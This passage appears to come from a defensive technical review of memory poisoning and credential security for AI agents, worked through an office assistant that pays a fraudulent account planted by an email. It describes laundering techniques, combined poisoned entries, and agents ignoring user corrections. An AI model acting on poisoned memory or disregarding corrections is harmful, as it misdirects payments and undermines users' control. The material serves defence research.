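The same rule would work as follows in the office example, with payments added to the actions it blocks:

1. On day 0 the session starts untainted. The assistant opens the inbox, and the harness marks the session tainted until it ends.
2. The assistant saves a note based on the attacker's email. The harness labels the note tainted because the session is tainted, without judging what the note says.
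3. On day 20 a new session starts untainted. The manager asks the assistant to pay a supplier, and the harness retrieves the note. This makes the new session tainted.
4. The assistant requests a payment to the account in the note. The harness sees that the session is tainted and refuses.

Das and colleagues prove that the attack cannot succeed under this rule. The attacker's note can influence a session only if the harness retrieves it, which taints the session. The assistant can send something only if the session is untainted, so it can't send anything in a session the note has influenced.

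The proof holds only if the harness recognizes every untrusted source and every tool that can send data out, including web search. The rule also doesn't stop the assistant from giving the manager a false account number, which the manager might then use to make the payment by hand.

### How taint spreads through memory

On day 20, the harness also marks as tainted every new entry the assistant saves after retrieving the note, including the manager's own instructions. Even entries that contain nothing from the attacker can then taint later sessions.

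Suppose that a share t of all entries is tainted and the harness retrieves eight entries for a request. If retrieval has nothing to do with the labels, the chance of picking up at least one tainted entry is

1 − (1 − t)⁸

The share of sessions that become tainted is 34% when 5% of memory is tainted, 57% at 10% and 83% at 20%. Those sessions then produce more tainted entries, so the share keeps rising unless someone deletes entries or clears their labels. Researchers call this label creep. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes labeling whole sessions as sound but unusable, because one untrusted web excerpt can make most of the memory inaccessible. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting all derived content would be safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

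One remedy is to label each entry by the specific text it came from. A preference that the manager states while the inbox is open could then stay untainted. *AgentKernel* takes this approach and accepts the risk that an attacker might obscure which source an entry came from and get it labeled too leniently, so it keeps separate limits on tools as a backstop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats how large a unit to label as an unsolved problem, because a language model combines text from many sources in one context.

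Dividing the work between agents also slows the spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Most of their experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. Their labels marked sensitive data instead of untrusted data, but both kinds of label spread the same way. Using more agents reduced the share of tool calls affected, and giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced it further.

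More agents also mean more connections to watch. If every agent can contact every other directly, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Gregory and colleagues found that even an ideal arrangement could not prevent the loss of utility, and concluded that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. A person could do this by approving an entry or an action, but that would mean more interruptions.

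### Laundering an untrusted origin

A label is useful only if it stays attached to the attacker's content. *MemLineage* (2026) stores a label with each memory entry so the label lasts across sessions. Fides, an earlier information-flow system, erases its labels at the end of each run.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that attackers can still defeat many of these defenses through laundering, which strips away the untrusted origin of an entry. The June 2026 paper describes three forms:

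- The agent summarizes a stranger's text in its own words, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's content, as when the company's support system returns a ticket that a stranger wrote.
- Several planted entries agree with each other and appear to be independent confirmation.

A filter that checks an entry's wording can fail against all three. A defense that traces each entry to its source can fail against the first two if the link to the source is missing or leads only to the trusted tool. Louck says MemLineage uses a language model to identify these links and treats the entry as trusted if the model finds none.

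### Binding authority to origin

Louck's own scheme, TMA-NM, records an entry's origin when the harness saves the entry. The origin depends on the channel the content arrived through, such as the user's prompt or an incoming email, and never on what the content says. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted entry, including summaries, stays untrusted. A trusted tool's output is untrusted if any of its input was untrusted.

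The scheme then checks consequential actions such as payments. When the important detail, such as the payee, comes from an untrusted entry, the harness allows the action only if two independent trusted sources confirm that detail or the user approves that exact action. Each approval works once and becomes invalid if the payee changes.

Louck tested the scheme on eight models, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight are now clearly less capable than the best models. The table gives attack success rates across all eight.

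| Defense | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing entries to their sources | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session information-flow control | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped the direct attack and each form of laundering in all 192 attempts at each, so the 95% confidence interval for each attack's success rate has an upper end of 2%. It also stopped every attempt in a reproduction of Trojan Hippo, where the attack succeeded 78% of the time both without a defense and with source tracing.

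The 68% for information-flow control does not apply to the rule in *Trojan Hippo*. For that comparison, Louck assumed that everything in long-term memory is clean, whereas Das and colleagues label memory entries too. Under their rule, a summary written after the assistant opens the inbox counts as tainted, even if it looks harmless.

Louck also gives a computer-checked proof that, in a small model with three memory entries and up to two sessions, no untrusted entry can cause a consequential action without the required confirmation. The check covered all 3,270 reachable states. A further argument, checked partly by computer and partly by hand, extends the result towards systems of any size.

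The proof assumes that the harness labels every origin correctly, that the confirming sources are independent, and that the attacker does not control the channel for user approvals. When Louck let the attacker control two independent trusted sources, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, but requiring three sources brought the success rate back to zero.

The first assumption matters most because Louck's rule requires no further confirmation for a payee that comes only from a supposedly trusted tool. If an attacker has already changed the company's supplier register, the assistant could pay the wrong account. The proof also doesn't cover contamination that spreads between agents through shared memory.

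### Can the protection be free?

Louck reports that TMA-NM keeps 100% of legitimate utility, the same as an agent with no defense. That figure covers legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed, so it measures something different from the 71 for information-flow control in *Trojan Hippo*. TMA-NM always required the user's approval for legitimate actions that depended on untrusted information and had no such confirmation. Das and colleagues gave the user no way to approve a blocked email, so they counted it as a failure.

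If a new customer emails the office and their address appears only in that email, the assistant can't reply under either scheme without the manager's help. This would lower the score in *Trojan Hippo* but not Louck's 100%.

TMA-NM is an improvement because it checks where the payee came from instead of blocking the whole session. The manager could open the inbox and then pay a supplier whose account number is in the company's register. Much of this benefit depends on having trusted sources. In a related test, utility fell from 96% to 77% when Louck removed the route for confirming untrusted information. Louck did not measure how often ordinary work has two independent sources. A company might have them for an established supplier but not for a new one. The manager would then have to approve payments to new suppliers, and might stop reading the requests carefully if there were too many.

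Confirming the payee doesn't show that the payment is due, either. An attacker could still prompt a second payment to a real supplier, and both sources would correctly confirm the account.

### Entries that are harmless until they meet

Some attacks use memory entries that look harmless separately. For example, an attacker might write in one entry that a supplier has two accounts, in another that the company should use the newer one, and in a third the newer account's number. A filter that checks each entry on its own may accept all three, but together they direct the agent to pay the attacker.

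*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on ten models with 1,227 test cases. The table shows how often the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended response.

| Type of attack | No defense | Consistency check on each new entry | Several defenses combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 45.4% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Several entries, harmless alone | 51.7% | 22.5% | 11.6% |
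| An entry that waits for a particular situation | 76.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped most single harmful entries but was much less effective against combinations. When the researchers removed all the planted entries from what the agent had retrieved, 88.9% of the corrupted responses became correct, which is good evidence that the combination caused the harm. The researchers already knew which entries to remove, but the owner of a real system would first have to find them.

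A combination works only if the harness retrieves enough of its parts together. A defense that gave less weight to unreliable sources during retrieval cut the success rate of combinations to 17.0%, but single harmful entries still succeeded 43.7% of the time. Dividing memory by task might also help by keeping the parts in different stores, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

All three parts would be tainted if they came from a stranger's email, because origin labels don't depend on whether an entry looks harmful. TMA-NM may still have a gap here, because it has to identify which entries supplied the payee. Louck acknowledges that a model could piece the payee together from several entries by reasoning within its context, where the harness can't follow each step. The rule in *Trojan Hippo* doesn't have to trace the payee, because it blocks the payment if any tainted part is retrieved.

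## What do short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials limit, and what do they leave open?

A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to a thief who finds it in last week's logs. Expiry barely hinders an attacker who is steering the agent, because the harness gets a new token whenever the old one expires. Narrow scopes and required approval for particular actions limit what that attacker can make the agent do.

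Most of the rules come from two specifications. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), which was still a draft in September, combines the original OAuth standard with the security advice that followed it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its July 2026 revision builds on OAuth 2.1. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and excludes tools that the harness runs directly on the user's computer, which take their credentials from the local environment.

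### How long a copied token stays useful

Suppose a token lasts for a time L and a thief copies it at a random moment. The token's age is then equally likely to be anything between zero and L, so on average it has half its life left:

average remaining life = L / 2

A token stolen at a random point in its lifetime has, on average, half that lifetime left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute one. In the worst case, the thief copies the token as soon as the service issues it and gets the full lifetime.

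A thief often needs time to find the copy, for instance by searching through stolen logs. If this takes a time d, shorter than L, the average usable time falls to

(L − d)² / (2L)

After a delay of one hour, the thief can still use the 90-day token for about 45 days, but the 15-minute token has expired. Short lifetimes therefore work best against old copies in logs, backups and chat transcripts. They do less against an attacker who has broken into the server where the harness keeps its tokens, because that attacker can take each new token as it arrives.

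Hardt and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens to limit the damage from a leak, but they set no maximum lifetime and let the service that issues the tokens decide how long they last. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short lifetimes without requiring them, and it sets no maximum.

A short-lived access token gives little protection if the thief also copies the refresh token. The issuer decides how long a refresh token lasts, and some issuers extend its life each time the application uses it. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a refresh token stays valid as long as somebody uses it at least once every seven days. This rule ends forgotten connections, but a thief could keep a stolen token valid indefinitely by using it once a week.

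Refresh token rotation can expose this kind of theft. Each time the application uses its refresh token, the issuer replaces it and stops accepting the old one. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the real application will later present a token that no longer works. The issuer can't tell which one is the thief, so it cancels the whole grant and the user has to give consent again.

How quickly rotation reveals a stolen refresh token depends on how often the agent renews its access. An assistant that renews every 15 minutes would reveal the theft within about 15 minutes of the thief's first renewal. If it sits idle over a weekend, the thief may keep access until Monday. Rotation can also raise a false alarm if the owner restores an old copy of the agent that contains a used refresh token.

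MCP requires rotation for public clients, which are applications that can't keep a secret of their own to prove their identity. Many programs on users' computers are public clients.

### Why expiry does not stop a steered agent

In the office example, the attacker's text influences the assistant from day 20 to day 45. If each token lasts 15 minutes, the harness could obtain 2,400 of them in a row during those 25 days, all properly, under the manager's original consent.

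The table shows how long the attacker can use the access if nobody revokes it and the harness can renew its tokens.

| Situation | 90-day token | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies only the access token, at a random moment | 45 days on average | 7.5 minutes on average |
| The same thief takes an hour to find the copy | About 45 days | None |
| An attacker steers the agent from day 20 to day 45 | 25 days | 25 days |

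Expiry would interrupt a steered agent if a person had to approve each renewal. But with 15-minute tokens, the manager would get 32 requests in an eight-hour day, none of them listing what the assistant planned to do next, so developers automate renewal. The manager could handle a weekly request, but would probably approve it on day 27 because nothing would look wrong yet.

A narrower scope prevents the agent from taking certain actions, however often it renews its token. If the assistant's payment token covers only existing suppliers, up to $500 a day, the attacker can't use the assistant to pay a new account, and the most the assistant can misspend in 25 days is 25 × $500 = $12,500. If the manager must also approve each payment, every payment requires a new authorization decision, and the blast radius by definition ends there. The protection then depends on whether the manager notices that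 a payment is wrong.

### What a scope can and cannot express

In OAuth, a scope is a list of short strings that each add some access, such as reading files or changing them. The service defines the strings, so a harness can't request anything narrower than the service offers. If a payment service has a single string for all payments, limiting payments to existing suppliers requires another control, such as a rule in the harness. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a token specify particular resources and actions, but the service has to support it.

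An ordinary scope also can't restrict how an agent combines its permissions. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email. The agent could read a confidential document and then email it to an outsider, and the service would accept both actions because each is within scope.

MCP limits where a token works. The client has to name the server it will use, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. Servers must not pass a client's token on to another service. These rules should stop a malicious tool server from using the token it receives to enter the user's other accounts. They don't limit what the agent does on the server where the token is valid.

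The protocol does less to keep scopes narrow over time. Suppose the assistant starts with permission to read files and then needs to change one. The server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token that covers this scope and all those it had requested before. Permissions therefore accumulate unless the developer adds a way to give them up. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, links this design to long-running work, in which an agent may need more privileges as new information arrives. Keeping earlier permissions makes such work smoother, but an attacker who compromises the assistant months later can also use a permission that the assistant needed only once.

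OAuth offers a partial remedy, because an application can use its refresh token to request an access token with less scope than the user approved. The harness could request a read-only token while the assistant sorts the inbox and a payment token only after the manager asks for a payment. The harness has to choose the token by a fixed rule, because if the model chooses, an attacker who steers it can have it request the wider token.

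### Narrowing authority at each delegation

An assistant may give part of its work to a sub-agent, which needs its own credentials. *AI Identity* (2026) warns against two shortcuts. Some agents reuse the user's token, so the service can't tell the agent from the user, and others use a permanent API key with broad access.

The alternative is an on-behalf-of token. The agent sends the issuer its own credential together with the user's token, and receives a new token that identifies both. The new token shows a service that the sub-agent is acting for the manager, and the audit log can record this.

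Identifying the parties does not limit what they can do. Containing a compromised sub-agent also requires that no delegation widen the scope. OAuth's token exchange, the standard way to get an on-behalf-of token, does not guarantee this. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out, the scope narrows only if the client asks for less. A client may receive more scope than an agent earlier in the chain had.

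Some token formats, such as macaroons and Biscuit, let any holder add restrictions before passing a token on, but later holders cannot remove them. For example, the assistant could add "read only" and "invoices folder only" before handing a token to a sub-agent.

Even this guarantee has a gap, because the rule allows a sub-agent's scope to equal the assistant's. An assistant steered by an attacker could therefore give its sub-agent all of its own permissions.

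### What agent software provides by default

Few popular tools for building agents include any of these controls. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 31 August 2026) compared four systems against eight requirements. It assumed that an attacker completely controls the model's output and asked whether the agent could still exceed its delegated authority.

The agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. They aren't meant to be authorization systems, so developers have to add the controls themselves. MCP did better. The last column of the table counts how many of nine existing standards, including MCP, the researchers judged to provide each control directly.

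| Requirement | MCP by default | Standards that directly provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each delegation to a person's consent | Partly | 3 |
| Narrow the scope at each delegation | No | 2 |
| Bind credentials to their holder | Partly | 3 |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | 5 |
| Rotate keys automatically | Partly | 1 |
| Spread revocations promptly | Partly | 0 |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | No | 0 |
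| Enforce the rules outside the model | Partly | 3 |

The evidence behind these ratings is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification for MCP. Their results for MCP are also inconsistent, since in another table they give it no credit for key rotation or revocation and partial credit for record-keeping. The "yes" for short-lived credentials is generous because the specification only recommends them.

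In practice, MCP servers may be less secure than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 study in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues examined 7,973 live remote servers. More than 40% offered their tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a separate program that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each delegation. They simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with an ordinary broad token, but only 1.5 on average through the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

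The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is weak evidence about real offices, because the researchers assumed that the broad token opened everything and chose how small each delegated task was. The simulation shows that the broker enforces the limits it receives, but not how narrow a company could make those limits without obstructing ordinary work. The researchers work for a company that sells a related product, and they have not yet tested the broker with a live model.

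The broker also can't detect a bad action within the delegated task. If the manager's assistant is allowed to pay suppliers, a request to pay a supplier's false invoice passes every check.

### Tokens that work only with a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A bound token works only for someone who can also prove they hold a particular secret key. OAuth 2.1 recommends binding, while MCP's rules for sending tokens describe bearer tokens.

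Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one way to do this:

1. The application creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key with its request for a token.
2. The issuer ties the token to the public key.
3. For each request to a service, the application uses the private key to sign a short proof. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
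4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the token belongs to that key.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. In another method, called mutual TLS, the application proves its identity with a certificate when it opens the connection.

The protection depends on where the application keeps the key. If the key is in a file next to the token, a thief can copy both. Some devices and browsers can hold a key that programs can use but not extract, which is much safer. A company that stores thousands of customers' tokens, as Drift's supplier did, would have to keep the keys where an intruder in its cloud account could not copy them.

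An attacker may be able to misuse the key without copying it. Fett and colleagues write that malicious code running inside a web application can use the key to sign its own requests, and that they know of no good defense except keeping the code out. InfoQ describes the same weakness in browsers. Malicious code can also sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable number.

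The harness holds the key and signs the agent's requests whether the manager or an attacker is steering the agent. Binding tokens to that key would make a token copied from the office assistant useless elsewhere, but it would not change anything the assistant itself did between day 20 and day 45. Dantuluri and Sundi found a similar limit in their broker, which accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent that owned it.

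### How quickly revocation takes effect

On day 45, the company will want to cancel the assistant's tokens immediately. How soon the cancellation takes effect depends on how each service checks tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, a 2013 standard by Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, compares two designs. In the first, the service checks a token with the issuer each time it receives one, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. In the second, the token contains its own details, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer. This saves time, but a revocation won't reach the service unless the companies have built a separate way to report it.

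The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A company can therefore revoke an application's refresh token while the application's access token keeps working until it expires. Even when an issuer supports revoking both, the revocation may reach some of its servers later than others.

A short credential lifetime caps this delay, and some designs depend entirely on short lifetimes. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, has no revocation checks in its first version and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens and notes that renewing them slows the agent down.

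A token has, on average, half its lifetime left when a thief copies it, so halving the lifetime halves the thief's time but doubles the number of renewals. An agent that runs all day must renew a 15-minute token 96 times for each connection, and a thief has an average of 7.5 minutes to use a stolen one. A five-minute token reduces that average to 2.5 minutes but needs 288 renewals a day.

Revocation becomes harder when agents in several companies delegate to each other. *VERA* (2026) argues that the owner should be able to cancel one delegation without shutting down everything connected to it. Suppose a bookkeeping agent works for both the office manager's assistant and the finance director's. If the company cancels either delegation, the agent should keep running under the other. If the company cancels both at once, the agent must stop. A system that worked out the effect of each cancellation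 separately and then combined the results would wrongly leave it running.

Some work may continue because the program doing it never received an instruction to stop. Jarmak describes a worker that keeps making changes after losing its authority to a replacement, because it has received no notice of the loss. The remedy is to number each period of authority and have the target system reject any change that carries an old number. If the assistant had started a long job on day 45, this check would block the job's later changes even if the cancellation never reached it.

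*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists memory poisoning as a reason to revoke an agent's access, along with leaked credentials, unusual call patterns, and the end of a task. It also distinguishes between suspension, retirement, and deletion, so on day 45 the company could suspend the assistant immediately and still have the records it needs to investigate.

### Interrupted jobs and repeated approvals

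Strict limits can break legitimate work. Suppose the assistant starts a long overnight job and its refresh token expires at 2 a.m. Under OAuth 2.1, the application then has to begin the consent process again, so the job may wait until the manager arrives or stop with only some records updated. Under the MCP specification, clients shouldn't assume they will get a refresh token, so they can't rely on one to avoid this problem.

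Long lifetimes and broad scopes avoid these failures, so developers have an incentive to choose them. A better choice for an overnight job may be a token that lasts as long as the job should take but covers only that job. A thief could use it for longer than a broader 15-minute token but could do much less with it.

Narrow scopes also mean more interruptions, because the manager may have to approve each new permission the assistant needs. MCP advises servers to request everything an operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't have to go through several rounds of consent. This reduces the interruptions, but the manager still has to decide whether the assistant should have the permissions.

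It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for actions that could do serious damage. Kenney and colleagues suggest requiring it for transfers, deletions, outside publication, bulk exports, changes to privileges and costly requests. For other actions, they recommend fixed checks outside the model of details such as the destination, type of request and amount of data. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, but somebody has to write and update them.

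Approvals that cover one exact action and work only once, like those in Louck's scheme, limit an attacker the most. But the harness has to keep a record that such an approval has been used, even if the owner later restores the agent from an earlier checkpoint.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

Kenney and colleagues use a vault to keep secrets away from the agent, a method they call vault-mediated execution. It works as follows:

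1. The owner stores a credential in the vault, together with the address of the service that accepts it.
2. The agent receives only the name of the connection, such as "GitHub".
3. When the agent needs the service, its code names the connection and sends a request without the credential.
4. A separate component outside the agent's sandbox adds the credential, but only if the request is going to the stored address.

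Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's vault on 27 September 2026 in two experiments, one with a connection to GitHub and one with a connection to FRED, an economic-data service. They wrote down the expected result of each check beforehand, and all 16 checks across the two experiments came out as expected.

In the main test of the vault, the agent's code asked GitHub who was logged in, and GitHub returned an authenticated account even though the code had supplied no credential. To check that the vault didn't send the credential everywhere, the researchers contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none received it. A request to OpenAI's service while the GitHub connection was active failed for lack of authentication, as it should have. Searches of the sandbox's settings and 12 common locations for password files found no secret.

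The connection to FRED failed because FRED expects the key in the web address, but someone had set up the vault to send it in a different part of the request. FRED rejected the request and no secret leaked, which is reassuring, but the same mistake could leave an office without access to a service. The researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security checks.

Sixteen chosen checks can show that the basic design works, but not how often it would fail. The study did not test redirects, which could send a request to a different address after the vault has approved it, or an attacker taking over the approved service. It also did not examine the vault's encryption or who inside the company can open the vault.

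The paper's own risk ratings show where a vault helps least. Each threat's score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent sends a secret to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Hidden instructions steer the agent | 25 | 12 |
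| A connection has excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |

The score for excessive permissions falls by only a quarter, because the vault does not narrow what a credential permits.

The scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The fall from 25 to 12 for hidden instructions deserves particular caution because neither experiment included such an attack. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established injection benchmark against an agent with a vault.

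A vault also gathers many credentials in one place, which makes it worth attacking. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure doesn't prove the intruders took or used every secret. But an intruder who opens a company's vault may get the credentials for every connection at once, whereas a leaked settings file might expose only one. The owner can limit that loss by storing narrowly scoped tokens in the vault instead of administrator keys, and by practicing replacing them all quickly.

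## How are poisoned memories found and removed?

Suppose the email on day 0 of the office example claimed that a supplier had changed banks, and on day 20 the assistant paid the false account. On day 45 the company knows about the payment but not the cause. An investigator has to trace the payment back to a memory entry and the entry back to the email, then find everything else the email influenced.

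### Connecting an action to an old entry

The investigator needs four records, all of which the harness must have made at the time.

| Record | What it needs to show | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the content came from, and when | An email from an unknown sender on day 0 |
| Write | What the agent stored, and what it was reading when it did | An entry with the "new" account number, saved while the inbox was open |
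| Retrieval | Which entries entered the context window for each request | That entry and seven others on day 20 |
| Action | The tool call, its details and the request behind it | The payment to the false account |

If the log of memory writes doesn't identify each entry's source, the investigator may find the bad entry but miss others from the same email. Ding and colleagues point out that an auditor without this log can only inspect the memory's current contents. An attacker who steers the agent might try to erase the log, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

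Retrieval is the easiest step to miss. If the agent searches its memory with a tool call, the search appears in the tool log, but many harnesses fetch memories before they call the model, without a tool call. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) puts the MINJA attack in this second group, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss the retrieval of the poisoned record.

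A logged search doesn't prove that the agent recalled the poisoned memory either, because the search may have returned other entries. The benchmark *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a poisoned memory as recalled only if the returned text includes the part that causes the harm. If nobody logged the results, the investigator can rerun the day-20 search, but it may return different entries because the memory has changed since then.

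Even a complete log shows only that an entry was present, not that it caused the payment. In their tests, Gao and colleagues combined the write log and the retrieved entries with the agent's output after they had removed the poison. They could then tell whether a defense had refused the poison, kept it from being retrieved or left it without effect.

Microsoft 365 Copilot already keeps part of this trail. According to Microsoft's June 2026 account, Copilot records each memory update in the organization's audit logs, and security staff can combine the "MemoryUpdated" field with their other data to investigate incidents or create alerts. Microsoft describes full traceability as a goal, which would link the content Copilot processed to the memories it saved and to how those memories influenced later conversations.

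An investigator with only update records could compare the time of each update with email arrival times. An entry saved a minute after the assistant opened a stranger's email is a good lead, but the timing doesn't prove where the entry came from or show which later sessions used it.

### MemAudit: replaying the event without each memory

In May 2026, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, proposed a way to find the responsible entries after an agent has done something harmful. The auditor doesn't need to know which entries are poisoned, but does need a test for whether an output is harmful. The method works as follows:

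1. The auditor collects the harmful events, with the request, the output and the retrieved entries for each.
2. MemAudit removes one retrieved entry, runs the request again and checks whether the output is still harmful. It repeats this for every retrieved entry.
3. It compares entries across the whole memory and uses a small language model to find those that contradict others on similar subjects.
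4. It combines the two results into one score and ranks the entries.
5. It removes the highest-ranked entries together, after it has analyzed every event. Removing them earlier would change the results for later events.

In step 2, an output scores h = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. An entry's influence on one event is

influence = h(original output) − h(output without the entry)

MemAudit adds up an entry's influence over all the events. For step 3, it takes each similar entry, multiplies the degree of contradiction by the degree of similarity, and adds up the results. After putting both scores on a common scale, it calculates

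suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × inconsistency

Tan and colleagues tested this on two versions of MINJA, the attack that works through a user's questions. In the first, poisoned records made up 20% of the memory and caused the agent to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that contained a particular word. In the second, they made up 15% of the memory and caused a shopping agent to buy the attacker's chosen product. The three models they tested are now well behind the best.

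The table shows attack success rates before and after the cleanup. Random deletion removed as many entries as MemAudit did.

| Task and model | Before | Random deletion | Replay only | Contradictions only | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
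| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

The 10% for DeepSeek is uncertain, because the paper gives 0% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test.

These impressive results depend heavily on the 0.6 weight. Between 24% and 36% of attacks still succeeded at a weight of 0.4, and between 19% and 40% succeeded at 0.8. The researchers compared the weights on the same two tasks, so a different attack might need a different weight, and an investigator would have no easy way to find it.

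Success rates also don't measure how accurately MemAudit identifies poisoned entries. Tan and colleagues report neither a detection rate (the share of poisoned entries removed) nor a false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate entries removed). On the question task, a successful cleanup restored correct answers to the attacked questions, so enough useful memory remained to answer them. The effect of the cleanup on unrelated work is unknown.

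The main work is replaying each harmful event once for every entry the agent retrieved. The question-answering agent retrieved five entries at a time, so 12 harmful answers would take 60 replays. A shopping replay can run to 15 steps. The rest can be done on one computer with a consumer graphics card, but the paper gives no running times. In the office, eight retrieved entries would require eight replays of the day-20 request, with the payment tool disconnected so that none sends money.

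### When poisoned entries support each other

Replaying an event without one entry can miss a poisoned entry if the attacker has planted others with the same effect. Suppose two entries give the false account number. If MemAudit removes either one, the assistant still pays the wrong account, so each entry's influence is 1 − 1 = 0. But if an attack needs three entries together, removing any one of them prevents the payment, so all three score 1.

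The contradiction check has a similar weakness. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that methods of this kind rely on forged entries looking unusual, but an attacker can make one look ordinary or plant so many that they become the norm. A contradiction also doesn't show which entry is false. If one false account number conflicts with the real one, both are suspect, and if five false entries agree, the real one may look like the outlier.

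MemAudit can fail abruptly as the share of poisoned entries grows. On the question task, it stopped every attack when up to 20% of entries were poisoned, but 40–70% of attacks succeeded at 25%. On the shopping task, the attack success rate rose from 0% when 15% of entries were poisoned to at least 80% at 24%. When too many entries are poisoned for MemAudit to work, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning all of it.

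A single email would normally account for far less than 20% of the office assistant's memory. But the attacker's share of the entries on one subject may be what matters. If the assistant has only four entries about a new supplier and three came from the attacker, most of them support the false version.

### Why correcting the agent is not a repair

On day 45, the manager might first tell the assistant that the account number is wrong. The assistant may use the right number for the next payment, but the harness can retrieve the wrong one again unless something changes the stored entry.

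In March 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a user's correction could undo a poisoned memory. In *From Storage to Steering*, they used GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two popular agent frameworks. They first got the agent to store a lasting preference for tools labeled as risky over equivalent safe ones. After the agent used a risky tool, the user explained that such tools might be unsafe and asked for the safe ones. The agents went back to the risky tools on later tasks in 100% of tests, across all models and both frameworks. The session stayed open throughout, so the agents had not lost the correction because a conversation ended.

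The 100% rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary products. The standing instructions told the agent to follow stored preferences, and the harness presented the bad preference again for each task. The correction also left the stored entry in place. The test did not cover an agent that replaced the entry when the user objected, which might have behaved differently.

Editing the memory entry itself helps. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a benchmark, PASB, in which agents stored a user's claim, sometimes with more confidence than the user had expressed. Editing the stored notes made the agents rely on the claim less in later sessions.

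The assistant can also save a correction as a new entry and leave the false account in place. A search might then return only the false account. The manager should therefore open the memory and check that the old entry is gone, even if the assistant has promised to remember the correction.

### Deleting everything made from the bad entry

By day 45, the email has several descendants in the assistant's memory.

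| Item | Made from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The stranger's email | – | Keep a copy as evidence, out of the assistant's reach |
| B. Summary of day 0 | A and the day's other emails | Rebuild from the other emails |
| C. Supplier's account number | A | Remove |
| D. Supplier profile | B, C and older records | Rebuild from the older records |
| E. Record of the day-20 payment | C | Keep for the accounts, but don't use it as an example |
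| F. Routine for paying suppliers | E | Remove, or rewrite and review |

If the manager deletes only C, the false account number may survive in D, E and F. The search index may also hold a separate copy of each item. Ding and colleagues find that deletion often edits one index and leaves copies elsewhere.

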